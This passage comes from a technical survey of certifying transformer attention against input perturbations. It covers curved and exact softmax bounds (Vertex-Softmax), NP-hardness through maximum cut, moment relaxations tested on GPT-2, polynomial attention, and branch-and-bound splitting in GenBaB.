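The right-hand side is 0 at t = 2, so over the whole box the baseline proves only that the weight is nonnegative, which is true of every softmax weight. Its upper bound is also loose, allowing a weight of 0.91 when the scores are equal even though the weight never exceeds 0.88 in the box.

### Curved bounds

Wei and colleagues reduce this loss by replacing fewer of the curves with straight lines. One of their lower bounds replaces the exponentials with chords but keeps the reciprocal, which gives a_2 ≥ 1/(4.76 + 1.81t) in the example. The bound is exact at both ends of a_2's range, 0.12 and 0.88.

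A second family of bounds starts from the logarithm of the weight. In the example, log a_2 = −log(1 + exp(t)) curves downwards, so its chord lies below it, and the exponential of the chord is another lower bound on a_2. This bound is also exact at both ends. When the scores are equal, it gives 0.32, compared with 0.21 for the first bound and a true value of 0.5. Wei and colleagues prove that the logarithmic upper bound is never looser than the reciprocal one for any number of tokens, but they prove the same for the lower bounds only with two tokens. For more tokens, they offer two logarithmic lower bounds. One measures every score relative to the token whose interval has the highest midpoint, and works better when one token dominates the row.

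A convex solver can use the curved bounds directly, but CROWN requires linear bounds, so Wei and colleagues use the tangent plane at the centre of the score box. They linearise once, after combining the steps, rather than at every step as the baseline does.

They compared these planes with the baseline on three adversarially trained MNIST networks with self-attention, using the first 500 test images. At an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.02, the best of the new planes raised the share of images certified from 67.8% to 81.2% on the smallest network, from 30.0% to 71.6% on the middle one, and from 13.0% to 41.2% on the largest. On a transformer for film reviews, the gain never exceeded 2.2 percentage points. Liu and colleagues also found a small improvement when they added this relaxation to their own text verifier.

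### A single plane for the whole softmax

*GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen et al., 2024) proposed a plane that needs no decomposition. A weight rises with its own token's score and falls as any other score rises, so it is lowest at a known corner of the box. GaLileo's lower plane passes through the weight at that corner. Along each edge leading away from the corner, the plane's slope is the smaller of the softmax's slope at the corner and its average slope along the edge. A similar plane through the corner where the weight is highest gives the upper bound. Each slope takes one short calculation, so the computation stays manageable as the number of tokens grows.

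This plane works well in the example with both scores in [−1, 1]. It equals the exact minimum, 0.12, at the worst corner, and its value is 0.33 when the scores are equal.

As published, though, the rule is not sound. For example, with two tokens whose scores lie in [0, 1] and [−1, 0], the weight of the first token is lowest when both scores are 0, where it equals 0.5. Raising the first score to 1 or lowering the second to −1 alone brings the weight to 0.731, so the rule sets both slopes to 0.231. At the opposite corner, where the scores are 1 and −1, the rule gives a lower bound of 0.5 + 0.231 + 0.231 = 0.962, but the actual weight is 0.881. The published proof splits the rise of the weight into one part per score, then treats each part as the whole rise from the lowest corner, so it counts some of the rise more than once.

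This matters for GaLileo's results because a radius computed from an unsound bound is not a certificate. GaLileo's code is not public, so it is unclear whether the software uses the published rule or a corrected one. Zhang and colleagues report radii up to 3.24 times those of the 2020 verifier on text models, although the largest ratio in their main comparison is 2.91. They also tested small vision transformers on 100 correctly classified MNIST images. The average ℓ∞ radius was 0.00068 with two layers, 0.000032 with three and 0.0000098 with four. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the largest is less than a fifth of one brightness step (1/255).

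### Solving the score-box problem exactly

In May 2026, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi showed that a verifier can compute the minimum of c·softmax(s) over the box directly, without the relaxation. They call this method Vertex-Softmax.

The first is that some corner of the box attains it. Write y_j = exp(s_j), so that y_j runs from L_j = exp(l_j) to U_j = exp(u_j). The objective becomes

R(y) = Σ c_j y_j / Σ y_j,

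an average of the coefficients in which token j has weight y_j. Now hold every y fixed except y_i. Let A be the sum of the other terms c_j y_j, and D the sum of the other y_j. Then

R = (c_i y_i + A) / (y_i + D), with derivative (c_i D − A) / (y_i + D)².

The sign of R's derivative with respect to y_i doesn't depend on y_i, so R only rises, only falls or stays constant as y_i crosses its interval, and it reaches its minimum over that interval at an endpoint. Starting from any minimum over all the coordinates, we can move them to endpoints one at a time without increasing R until we reach a corner. This property of ratios has been known since the 1960s.

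On its own it doesn't help much, since a row of 49 tokens has 2^49 corners, more than 500 trillion. The second fact leaves only 50 of them. Let ρ be the minimum. Every y in the box satisfies R(y) ≥ ρ, and multiplying by the positive number Σ y_j gives

Σ (c_j − ρ) y_j ≥ 0,

with equality at the minimum. A y that minimises R therefore also minimises this sum, and here each token contributes its own separate term. The term for token j is smallest with y_j at its upper end if c_j is below ρ, and at its lower end if c_j is above ρ. If the two are equal, the choice makes no difference. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, reaches the same conclusion from the derivative of the objective with respect to s_j, which is a_j times the difference between c_j and the objective.

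We don't know ρ in advance. But once the coefficients are in increasing order, the ones below ρ must be the first m of them, for some m between 0 and K. That leaves K + 1 candidates:

τ_m = (Σ_{j≤m} c_j U_j + Σ_{j>m} c_j L_j) / (Σ_{j≤m} U_j + Σ_{j>m} L_j).

The algorithm is short:

1. Sort the tokens by coefficient.
2. Subtract the largest upper score bound from all score bounds, which changes no ratio and prevents overflow, and take exponentials.
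3. Compute running sums of U_j and c_j U_j from the left, and of L_j and c_j L_j from the right.
4. Compute every τ_m from these sums and return the smallest.

Sorting dominates the cost, which grows in proportion to K log K.

For the three tokens with c = (0, 1, 3) and exponentials between 1 and 3, the four candidates are 1.33, 0.8, 0.86 and 1.33. The minimum, 0.8, is below the second token's coefficient of 1, so that token's score belongs at the lower end. If we change the third coefficient from 3 to 5, the candidates become 2, 1.2, 1.14 and 2. The minimum, 1.14, is now above 1, so the second token's score belongs at the upper end. Nothing about the second token has changed, so the choice of endpoint cannot be made for each token separately.

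### What the score intervals leave out

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no sound method given only c and the score intervals can produce a tighter lower bound than Vertex-Softmax. Such a method cannot rule out any point of the box, so its bound must hold at every point, including the corner where the minimum lies. The bound therefore cannot exceed that minimum, which is what Vertex-Softmax returns. This holds for every c and every box.

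The result depends on the restriction to intervals. In the earlier example with c = (0, 1) and both scores in [−1, 1], if every change to the image moves the two scores by the same amount, the weight of the second token is always 0.5, but the best lower bound from the intervals is still 0.12. The difference of 0.38 comes from treating the scores as independent, and no softmax bound based on the intervals alone can remove it.

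A plane can recover part of this difference, because it is a function of the scores. If both scores are the same linear function of the pixels, they cancel in s_1 − s_2 when the verifier substitutes backwards, and the plane's value at equal scores becomes the bound. For the example, the published formulas give these lower bounds on the second weight:

| Method | Scores independent (true minimum 0.12) | Scores always equal (true value 0.5) |
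|---|---|---|
| Separate linear steps | 0 | 0.21 |
| Tangent plane, reciprocal form | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Tangent plane, logarithmic form | 0 | 0.32 |
| GaLileo plane | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Vertex-Softmax | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Vertex-Softmax is therefore not always the tightest choice inside a verifier. Its bound is at least as tight as that of any sound plane when both use only the box, but it may be looser when the scores are strongly dependent and linear bounds preserve that dependence. Using a separate lower bound for each value also discards any dependence between scores and values. Ataei analyses this loss, and the next section covers it.

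### From one row to the margin

Vertex-CROWN builds the exact solution into a verifier. CROWN computes the score intervals for every row of every head. A backward pass from the margin then gives the coefficients for the attention output, and the verifier multiplies these by the values and takes lower bounds to obtain c. The verifier solves each row exactly and adds the row minima to the lower bound on everything that bypasses the attention weights, such as the residual connection. The sum is a sound lower bound on the margin, but it can be too low because the worst scores for one row may come from a different image than the worst scores for another.

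For networks with a feed-forward block after the attention, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi use a hybrid that computes both the ordinary CROWN bound and the Vertex-CROWN bound for each rival class and keeps the larger one. Both bounds are sound, so the larger one is too.

All the networks in their experiments have a single attention block and no layer normalisation.

The first comparison of softmax bounds used random score problems, with 600 trials for each row length from 4 to 128 tokens. Vertex-Softmax always had the highest average lower bound. Compared with the curved bounds of Wei and colleagues, it narrowed the gap between bound and attack by 13% with 4 tokens and by 20% with 128, and it was 3 to 24 times faster. But neither method certified any trial with 32 or more tokens, so most of the gap in these problems has other causes. A reimplementation of GaLileo came closer to the exact bound,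 certifying 16.5% of trials with 4 tokens compared with 18.0% for the exact bound, but it took about 60 times as long.

The largest gains came on small MNIST classifiers in which a linear classifier follows the attention directly. The rates below are shares of correctly classified images, averaged over two or three trained networks with 500 to 1,000 images each:

| Task | ε | CROWN | Vertex-CROWN |
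|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 and 1, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| Digits 0 and 1, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| Digits 0 and 1, 16 tokens | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| Digits 0 and 1, 49 tokens | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| All ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

In the 16-token binary task of telling 0 from 1, the average CROWN lower bound on the margin fell from 1.9 at ε = 0.02 to −74.5 at ε = 0.05, while the Vertex-CROWN bound fell from 4.6 to −2.1. The score boxes widen with ε, and the linear relaxation of the softmax becomes very loose on wide boxes. On the harder task of classifying all ten digits, the exact method raises the certification rate about fourfold at ε = 0.02, but 87% of the correctly classified images still have no certificate.

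A feed-forward block after the attention reduces the benefit. The 500 Fashion-MNIST evaluations described earlier used five networks, with an average accuracy of 70.8%, and tested each on 100 images. The hybrid raised certified accuracy from 5.6% to 14.0% at ε = 0.02, but only from 45.6% to 48.4% at ε = 0.01, where the score boxes are narrower. It improved the margin bound on 99.7% of the correctly classified images at ε = 0.02 and on 31% at ε = 0.01. For a smaller version of the network, with 67.2% accuracy, it raised certified accuracy from 9.6% to 25.2% at ε = 0.02. On greyscale CIFAR-10 images, where accuracy was only 34.6%, certified accuracy at ε = 0.01 rose from 0.4% to 2.6%.

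The hybrid is also slower than CROWN alone, taking 1.13 seconds per image on a similar MNIST network compared with 0.11. The authors estimate that sorting and comparing the candidates took about 0.0002 of the 1.13 seconds. Nearly all the rest went into computing the score intervals, the value bounds and the linear bounds on the feed-forward block.

Plain CROWN is a weak baseline, so on small attention blocks Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also compared their method with α-CROWN and with branch-and-bound, which splits the problem into cases. The first two rows below cover 24 synthetic trials each, and the other two cover a trained image classifier with several heads and a residual connection:

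| Setting | CROWN | α-CROWN | Vertex-CROWN | Branch-and-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens, dimension 16, ε = 0.05 | 12.5% | 50.0% | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| 4 tokens, dimension 32, ε = 0.03 | 8.3% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 29.2% |
| Residual block, ε = 0.03 | 31.3% | 41.0% | 33.7% | not reported |
| Residual block, ε = 0.05 | 0.0% | 6.7% | 16.3% | not reported |

Vertex-CROWN took less than a tenth of a second per trial, and α-CROWN took between 1.5 and 3.7 seconds. Branch-and-bound had a limit of 600 seconds and averaged 268 and 395 seconds in the two synthetic settings. Of its 48 trials, it left 25 undecided, stopped with an error on 4, and refuted none. More time might therefore reverse the ranking of the methods. With 24 trials per setting, the 12.5-point lead in the first row is a difference of three trials.

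On the residual block, α-CROWN certifies more images at ε = 0.03 because it can tune its bounds across the whole network and keep more of the dependence between scores. At ε = 0.05, solving the softmax exactly certifies more. The score boxes are wider at this radius, and the exact solution tightens the bounds by more than losing the dependence loosens them.

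## Why attention is hard to bound exactly

The exact softmax bound in the previous section lets each attention score vary freely within its interval. In an attention head, the scores and the values come from the same tokens, so many combinations that the intervals allow never occur. A verifier that excluded all of these would find the head's true worst case. Ataei works out when an efficient method can find this worst case exactly, and how closely it can be approximated efficiently otherwise.

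### The worst case of one head

Take one head with fixed weights, and let each token move within its own box or ball. Then read the head's output for one query along a fixed direction, such as the direction that separates two class scores. This gives a single number,

φ = a_1·h_1 + … + a_n·h_n,

where a_j is the attention weight of token j and h_j is its value along that direction. Ataei looks for the largest φ that the allowed tokens can produce. A certificate in this section is therefore an upper bound, and its slack is the distance from the true worst case. Reversing the direction gives the lower bounds that a proof about a margin needs.

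The computation of φ has two nonlinear parts before the final average, the product of query and key that gives each score and the softmax. The softmax is easier to bound. If one score rises by 0.1 and the others stay fixed, the absolute changes in all the weights add up to at most 0.05, regardless of the number of tokens in the row. When each score varies independently within an interval and the values are fixed, sorting finds the exact worst case. The product is difficult to bound when the query and key can both vary.

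### A score that encodes maximum cut

Ataei proves this using maximum cut, a classic graph problem. The goal is to divide a graph's points into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. In a triangle, the best division cuts two of the three edges. Maximum cut is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in the class NP. No such method exists unless P = NP, which most researchers think is false.

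The proof builds an attention head whose largest output reveals the maximum cut. It uses a matrix that Alon and Naor constructed in *Approximating the Cut-Norm via Grothendieck’s Inequality*. The key has one free coordinate y for each point of the graph, and the query has two free coordinates, x and x′, for each edge. All of them range from −1 to 1. An edge between points p and r contributes

x·(y_p − y_r) + x′·(y_r − y_p)

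to the score. With all other coordinates fixed, the score is linear in any one of them, so some corner of the box, where every coordinate is −1 or 1, attains the maximum. At a corner, the signs of the y coordinates divide the points into two groups. If p and r are in the same group, both brackets are zero. If they are in different groups, the brackets are 2 and −2, and the query can choose x and x′ to collect 4. Dividing the total by four times the number of edges makes the largest possible score equal to the share of edges in the maximum cut.

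The head has only two tokens, a query and a key. The query also attends to itself, with a score of 0 and a value of 0, while the key has a value of 1. The output is therefore 1/(1 + exp(−s)), which rises with the key's score s. For the triangle, the largest score is 2/3 and the largest output is 0.661. If the best division cut only one edge, the largest output would be 0.583. Deciding whether the output can exceed 0.62 therefore also decides whether a cut of two edges exists, and the same argument works for any graph. The values are fixed and the head has no feed-forward block, so the hardness must come from the product of query and key.

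Approximate bounds can also be hard to compute. Ataei rescales the score to range over an interval of length between 1.12 and 2, so the ratio of the two attention weights varies by a factor of between 3 and 7. No polynomial-time method can then guarantee an upper bound within 1/200 of the output's range for every such head, unless P = NP. A bound that close would determine the largest score to within a factor of 1.038, and Johan Håstad had already proved that approximating maximum cut to within a factor below 17/16 (about 1.063) is NP-hard.

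The largest score can be bounded from above by replacing every −1 or 1 in the maximisation with a unit vector. This gives a semidefinite program, a convex problem that solvers handle efficiently. Alon and Naor explain that its answer is at most 1.783 times the true maximum. Khot and O’Donnell (2009) derived a limit on improving such estimates from the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard some problems are to approximate. In the sharpest version of this limit, which Ataei cites, the conjecture implies that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a smaller factor than the semidefinite program does, unless P = NP.

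These theorems concern worst-case heads, so good bounds may still be possible for most trained heads. They also don't show that exact methods need exponential time. Claims of that kind often rest on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* describes a proof that the hypothesis is false.

The shape of the sets also matters, because the construction relies on the corners of a box. For two tokens in balls centred at zero, with fixed values, the largest score is easy to compute. Ataei leaves open how hard the problem is for balls when there are more keys or the values vary.

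### Cases with an exact answer

If the query is fixed, each score depends on one token only, and the worst case becomes easy to compute. The method asks whether the output can reach some threshold λ. Since the output is a ratio with the positive denominator Σ exp(s_j), this is the same as asking whether

Σ exp(s_j)·(h_j − λ) ≥ 0

for some allowed input. Each term now involves a single token, so the method can maximise the terms separately and add up the results. Repeating the test for different thresholds homes in on the worst case.

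Consider an example with two keys, adapted from Ataei. The first key has score 0.5t and value 1 − 2t, where t ranges from −0.1 to 0.1, so its score rises as its value falls. The second has score 0 and value 0. The output exceeds a threshold exactly when the sum of e^score × (value − threshold) over the two keys is positive. For a threshold of 0.6, the first key's term is largest at t = −0.1, where it equals 0.571, and the second key's term is −0.6. The sum is therefore negative for every t, and no input reaches an output of 0.6. For a threshold of 0.58, the sum is positive at t = −0.1, so some input exceeds it. Testing more thresholds leads to the true worst case, 0.585, which also occurs at t = −0.1.

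The method works for tokens in boxes, ellipsoids and zonotopes. For each token, the possible pairs of score and value form a polygon or a filled ellipse, and finding the best point in that shape takes a short calculation. With a fixed query, computing the exact worst case for one head of GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, took a median of 0.13 seconds.

When each token can be replaced only from a list of allowed substitutes, such as a word's synonyms, the problem can be solved exactly even if the query varies. The verifier fixes each candidate for the query in turn, solves the resulting problem and keeps the largest answer. Twenty tokens with ten candidates each can form 10^20 inputs, but the calculation needs only about 1,900 attention scores.

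This depends on having a single head that reads the substituted tokens directly. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) analyses transformers with a fixed vocabulary, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. If a final head reads the whole sequence and its query depends on only a few nearby tokens, exact certification takes polynomial time. But with two attention layers of one head each, proving that no allowed input produces a given output is co-NP-complete, so again no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. This holds even without feed-forward blocks or normalisation.

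In a vision transformer, perturbing the whole image changes every patch, so the queries of the patch tokens vary along with the keys, and the fixed-query method doesn't apply to them. The class token's query, however, is constant in the first layer, because the token has not yet received any information from the image. If the normalisation before the attention is linear, the method gives the exact worst case for each of the class token's heads in that layer. In later layers, the class token also depends on the image, and the method's assumption that the tokens vary independently of one another no longer holds.

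### First-order and second-order accuracy

When no efficient exact method is available, the next question is how quickly a certificate's slack shrinks with the perturbation. Suppose every token can move by at most ρ. For small ρ, the range of the head's output is roughly proportional to ρ. A certificate has first-order accuracy if its slack is at most a constant times ρ, so the slack may remain a fixed share of the output's range however small ρ is. With second-order accuracy, the slack is at most a constant times ρ², so its share of the range shrinks towards zero as ρ does.

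The two-key example shows why the slack in bounds based on separate intervals shrinks only roughly in proportion to the perturbation. The score of the first key lies between −0.05 and 0.05, so its weight lies between 0.4875 and 0.5125. Its value lies between 0.8 and 1.2. A method that uses only these intervals must combine the highest weight with the highest value, which gives an upper bound of 0.615. But the value is highest at t = −0.1, where the weight is lowest, so the true maximum is 0.585. The slack is therefore 0.030, or 17% of the output's true range of 0.410 to 0.585. For a perturbation ten times smaller, the slack is still 15% of the range, and it never falls below a seventh.

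No sound method can avoid this slack using the intervals alone. If the score and value of the first key depended on separate coordinates, the intervals would be the same but the output could reach 0.615, so a sound bound has to cover that case too. The exact softmax solution of Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, with each value at its highest, also gives 0.615 here because it doesn't account for how the values depend on the scores.

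Ataei's simpler certificate is of this kind. It finds the worst attention weights that the score intervals allow and combines them with the highest value of every token. Its slack is at most the width of the widest score interval times half the spread of the values. In the example, this bound is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, twice the actual slack. The certificate takes 1.4 seconds for a million keys once the intervals are known. It is almost exact when one key's score is far above all the others throughout the region.

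### Relaxing the whole head at once

To reach second-order accuracy, a certificate has to keep track of how the scores and values depend on each other. Ataei's second certificate does this with an exponential cone moment relaxation, which turns the problem for the whole head into a single convex optimisation problem:

1. Give every product a variable of its own. The output in the example is a − 2at, where a is the weight of the first key. Writing P for the product at makes the output a − 2P, which is linear. If the query varies, products of query and key coordinates get their own variables too, which makes the scores linear.
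2. Tie these variables to their factors. List the number 1, all token coordinates and all attention weights, and arrange the products of every pair in a square table, the moment matrix. For a real input, all rows of the table are multiples of one another. That condition is not convex, so the relaxation requires only that the table be positive semidefinite, which means that no squared combination of the listed quantities can come out negative. This limits how far P can stray from at.
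3. Tie the weights to the scores. The logarithm of a weight equals its score minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator. The relaxation requires each weight to be at least the exponential of this number, a convex condition that the exponential cone expresses exactly. From above, it bounds the weight by a chord of the exponential.
4. Add conditions that every real input satisfies. For example, the weights sum to one, and (a − a_lo)·(a_hi − a) ≥ 0 for a weight with the interval [a_lo, a_hi].

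Every real input satisfies all these conditions, so the optimum cannot be lower than the true worst case. In the two-key example, t = −0.1 now forces the score to −0.05 and the weight to 0.4875, and the solver returns the true worst case to within its numerical precision. The last condition in step 4 matters. When Ataei replaced it with a weaker one in tests on artificial heads, the slack shrank almost in proportion to ρ.

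Ataei proves that the slack of this relaxation is at most

K + η·R + ½ Σ_j (a_j,hi − a_j,lo)·v_j.

Here K accounts for the chords in step 3. A chord allows a token somewhat more weight than the softmax would, and the extra weight raises the output only if the token's value is above the average. The number η bounds the part of a score that comes from multiplying the query's movement by the key's, and R is half the spread of the values. In the last term, v_j is the most that token j's value can move. All three terms shrink in proportion to ρ².

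In the example, η is zero because the query is fixed. K is about 0.0001 and the last term is 0.0025, so the slack is at most 0.0026, compared with the 0.030 lost by using separate intervals. Reducing the perturbation tenfold makes this bound about a hundred times smaller. The number of tokens and their dimension don't appear in the formula, although they can affect the quantities in it.

No analysis could prove a higher order for this relaxation. Suppose the first key moves in a disc of radius ρ, with the score depending on one axis and the value on the other. At ρ = 0.1, the separate intervals give a bound of 0.615, while the true worst case is about 0.601. The relaxation's slack is about 0.0001, and Ataei proves that this slack shrinks in proportion to ρ² and no faster.

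Solvers for such problems return approximate answers, which can be slightly too low. In 230 of 60,154 cases in a preliminary run, the solver's answer was below a value known to be attainable. Ataei therefore computes a safe upper bound from the solver's output, with an allowance for rounding errors. The allowance is generous, but Ataei doesn't prove that it covers every rounding error.

### What bounding one operation at a time costs

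Linear bound propagation relaxes each nonlinear operation separately. Ataei proves that this adds up the operations' worst cases, even when no single input can produce them all.

On a disc of radius 0.1 centred at the origin, x² + y² has a maximum of 0.01. Any linear upper bound on x² over the interval from −0.1 to 0.1 must be at least 0.01 at both ends. Its value in the middle is the average of its values at the ends, so it is at least 0.01 there too, whatever its slope. The same is true of y², so the two bounds add up to at least 0.02 at the centre of the disc, where x² + y² is zero.

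On a square with |x| ≤ 0.1 and |y| ≤ 0.1, the two terms reach their maxima together at the corners, so nothing is lost. But the loss returns if the operations act on overlapping combinations of the inputs. For example, (x + y)² and (x − y)² each reach 0.04 on this square, but their sum never exceeds 0.04. Bounding each term separately with a linear function gives an upper bound of at least 0.08 for the sum.

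Layer normalisation has the same problem on a much larger scale. The variance of a token is an average of squares. When a token with 768 entries moves within a ball, bounding each square separately overestimates the second-order part of the variance by a factor of 767.

The theorem covers only the remainder of a function after subtracting its linear approximation at the original input. Linear bounds carry the linear part through the network without this loss. Ataei measured the remainder for blocks of GPT-2 in 132 cases and predicted that operation-by-operation bounds would be loose by a median factor of 140. At small radii, CROWN's bounds were 1.3 to 2.3 times as large as the sum of separate maxima in this calculation. With few exceptions, CROWN was loosest in the cases with the largest predicted looseness.

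### Tests on GPT-2

Ataei also compared the certificates with linear bound propagation on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, using five short sentences. Each normalised token that a head reads can move within a ball whose radius is a fixed fraction of the token's norm. In half the cases the query stays fixed, so the bounds can be compared with the exact worst case. For a varying query, Ataei used the highest output found by a search, so those figures also include any shortfall in the search. The search nearly matched the exact worst case whenever the query was fixed, which suggests that the shortfall is small.

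The table shows the median slack as a percentage of the output's range:

| Query | Relative radius | CROWN | α-CROWN | First-order certificate | Moment relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.002 | 2.0% | 1.6% | 17.2% | 0.4% |
| Fixed | 0.02 | 25.5% | 19.9% | 21.5% | 4.8% |
| Varying | 0.001 | 8.3% | 7.2% | 20.5% | 0.9% |
| Varying | 0.01 | 217% | 172% | 26.9% | 9.8% |

The moment relaxation gave a tighter bound than both CROWN and α-CROWN in all 5,760 cases, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. With a varying query, its bound was 8 times tighter than CROWN's at the smallest radius and 22 times tighter at the largest. Running α-CROWN for up to 500 steps made almost no difference, as expected from the theorem on separate maxima.

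CROWN's slack also shrank at least as fast as ρ² in these tests, although nobody has proved that it always does. The moment relaxation's measured advantage is therefore a smaller constant rather than a faster rate. The simpler certificate is much looser than CROWN at small radii, but its slack grows so slowly relative to the range that it is far tighter than CROWN at a radius of 0.01 with a varying query.

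These radii are small, but attention scores in GPT-2 are sensitive. When every token can move by 1% of its length, the proved interval for the least certain attention weight typically spans a factor of about 14. In a wider set of tests at this radius, including longer contexts, the moment relaxation came within 10% of the output's range in only 37% of cases. Splitting the score intervals into smaller cases helps. On one sentence, 24 solves per head reduced the median slack from 8.7% of the range to 2.0%.

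The moment relaxation is also slow. With five tokens and a varying query, it took a median of 22 seconds per case, compared with less than a second for α-CROWN. With 13 tokens, the moment matrix had 2,510 rows and the relaxation took 382 seconds. A vision transformer that cuts a 224 × 224 pixel image into 16 × 16 patches has 197 tokens, so with heads of the same size, the moment matrix would have about 38,000 rows. Ataei describes a sparser version that keeps the second-order guarantee and grows only in proportion to the number of keys, but doesn't measure how much looser it is.

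Ataei certifies one attention head at a time and assumes that each token moves independently within its own set, but has not certified a whole network or tested an image model. Beyond the first layer of a vision transformer, all tokens depend on the same pixels. A verifier could still enclose each token in a ball and apply the method soundly, but the certificate would then have to cover many combinations of tokens that no image produces.

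### Attention without the softmax

Changing the attention mechanism can also make exact analysis possible. The next section covers sparsemax, a piecewise linear replacement for the softmax. Lightning self-attention removes the softmax and uses the raw scores as weights. Every output is then a sum of products of three input numbers, one from each of the query, the key and the value.

*Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) studies this design with a single attention layer, followed by a linear map to two class scores. The difference g between the scores is a cubic polynomial, and the prediction changes at the decision boundary, where g = 0. The largest ℓ2 radius that any method could certify is therefore the distance from the input x0 to the nearest point on that boundary.

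At the nearest point, the straight line from x0 meets the boundary at a right angle. In equations,

g(x) = 0 and x − x0 = λ·∇g(x)

for some number λ, where ∇g is the gradient of g. These equations can have many solutions. A numerical method known as homotopy continuation starts from a simpler system with known solutions and follows them as it gradually changes that system into the desired one. It finds every isolated solution, including those with complex coordinates. The real solution closest to x0 gives the exact radius.

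The number of complex solutions measures how complicated the search is. An ellipse in the plane has four and a circle has two. For a typical cubic boundary in N variables, the number is 3·(2^N − 1), which roughly doubles with each added variable. Alexandr and colleagues found fewer solutions for lightning attention, with the exact number depending on its dimensions:

| Input numbers | Typical cubic boundary | Lightning attention |
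|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45 | 7 to 39 |
| 6 | 189 | 7 to 143 |
| 8 | 765 | 7 to 479 |
| 10 | 3,069 | 7 to 1,155 |

For two tokens of two numbers each, the simplest version has 17 solutions. The count depends more on the length of the tokens than on the number of tokens. With ten input numbers and otherwise equal settings, five tokens of length two gave 117 solutions, and two tokens of length five gave 481. Limiting the rank of the matrix that produces the scores lowers the count, because the boundary then depends on fewer combinations of the inputs.

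Alexandr and colleagues have no general formula for these counts. Their largest attention layer has ten input numbers, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. Scaling homotopy continuation to much larger networks remains an open problem.

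## Branch-and-bound and exact solvers

Solving polynomial equations gives exact answers only for attention layers with about ten inputs. Verifiers for larger networks usually tighten their bounds with branch-and-bound, which divides a problem into cases and computes linear bounds for each.

### Splitting one range

Linear bounds get tighter as ranges get narrower, so a verifier that fails on a whole range can try again on parts of it. Suppose one quantity x varies between −1 and 1, and the margin is

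m = 0.35 + x⁴ − x².

The true minimum is 0.10, at x = ±0.71. A verifier that bounds x⁴ and x² separately with straight lines gets these results:

| Range of x | Upper line for x² | Lower line for x⁴ | Lower bound on m |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.65 |
| 0 to 1 | x | x − 0.47 | −0.12 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5x | 0.5x − 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1.5x − 0.5 | 1.5x − 0.81 | 0.04 |

The proof fails on the whole range and on each half, but succeeds on each quarter. The bounds on the negative side are the same by symmetry, so bounding the four quarters separately proves that m is positive everywhere. If the bound on one half had been positive, that half would not have needed splitting.

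The certified bound is the lowest of the four, 0.04. More splits would bring it closer to 0.10 but, unlike with ReLUs, it would never reach 0.10 exactly.

The number of cases can double with each quantity that is split. Splitting ten quantities once each gives up to 1,024 cases, and halving the range of every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image would give 2^3072. Verifiers for image networks therefore usually split a few well-chosen intermediate quantities instead of the pixels.

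### How GenBaB chooses a split

Most earlier branch-and-bound verifiers handled only ReLU networks, and a few also handled S-shaped functions such as the sigmoid. GenBaB, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2024, can split the input of any nonlinear operation, including the products, exponentials and quotients in attention.

GenBaB starts with tuned linear bounds and begins splitting only if they fail. It keeps a pool of unproved cases, each with its own list of ranges for the intermediate quantities, and repeats four steps:

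1. Take a case from the pool.
2. Choose an intermediate quantity and a point within its range.
3. Create two cases, one with the range below that point and one with the range above it.
4. Bound the margin in both. Discard a case if its bound is positive, and otherwise return it to the pool.

The proof is complete when the pool is empty. The cases together cover every image in the perturbation region, so a poor split slows the proof but cannot make it unsound. In practice, the software handles many cases in parallel on a graphics processor.

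GenBaB can split the range of any quantity that enters a nonlinear operation, and one quantity may enter several. For example, an entry of a query vector multiplies the matching entry of every key, so narrowing its range tightens the bounds on many products at once.

The next choice is where to split. For a ReLU, zero is the only sensible point. For a curved function, the midpoint of the range is not always the best point. For example, the exponential on the range from 0 to 2 can be bounded above by a chord and below by the tangent at the midpoint. The area between the two lines is 2.95. Splitting at 1 and drawing new lines on each side reduces the total area to 0.78, while splitting at 1.16 reduces it to 0.72. The better point is to the right of the midpoint because the exponential bends more sharply there.

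GenBaB measures looseness by this area. Before it verifies any image, it finds the best split point for each range in a grid between −5 and 5 and stores the results in a table. The grid has steps of 0.01 for functions of one input and 0.1 for functions of two. If a quantity enters several operations, GenBaB adds their areas or volumes. During verification, it looks up the nearest range in the table, or splits at the midpoint if the table has no valid entry. Building the table for a vision transformer took 746 seconds, but GenBaB reuses it for every image.

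### Estimating the benefit and recomputing the bounds

To find the most useful split, a verifier could run a full backward pass for every candidate, but this would take far too long. GenBaB estimates the result instead. During the initial run, it saves linear functions of the pixels that bound each candidate from below and above. To evaluate a split of some quantity z, it recomputes the lines only for the operations that z enters. For each of the two cases, this gives a bound of the form

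m ≥ A·z + c.

GenBaB then replaces z with its saved bound in terms of the pixels and takes the minimum over the region, skipping the layers in between. Suppose one case gives m ≥ 0.5z + 0.1, and the saved bound is z ≥ x1 − x2, where x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.4 can each move by 0.1. Then z is at least −0.1, and the estimate for m is 0.05. An older rule for ReLU networks stops the pass early and drops the remaining linear terms, which makes its estimates less accurate.

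Shi and colleagues measured the effect of these choices on networks without attention. For a network with four layers of 100 units and GELU activations, the older rule with midpoint splits certified 64 of 100 hard images. Switching to the new estimate raised this to 74, and adding the table of split points raised it to 82. In a same-size network with sine activations, the counts were 9, 56 and 60, so better estimates can matter much more than better split points.

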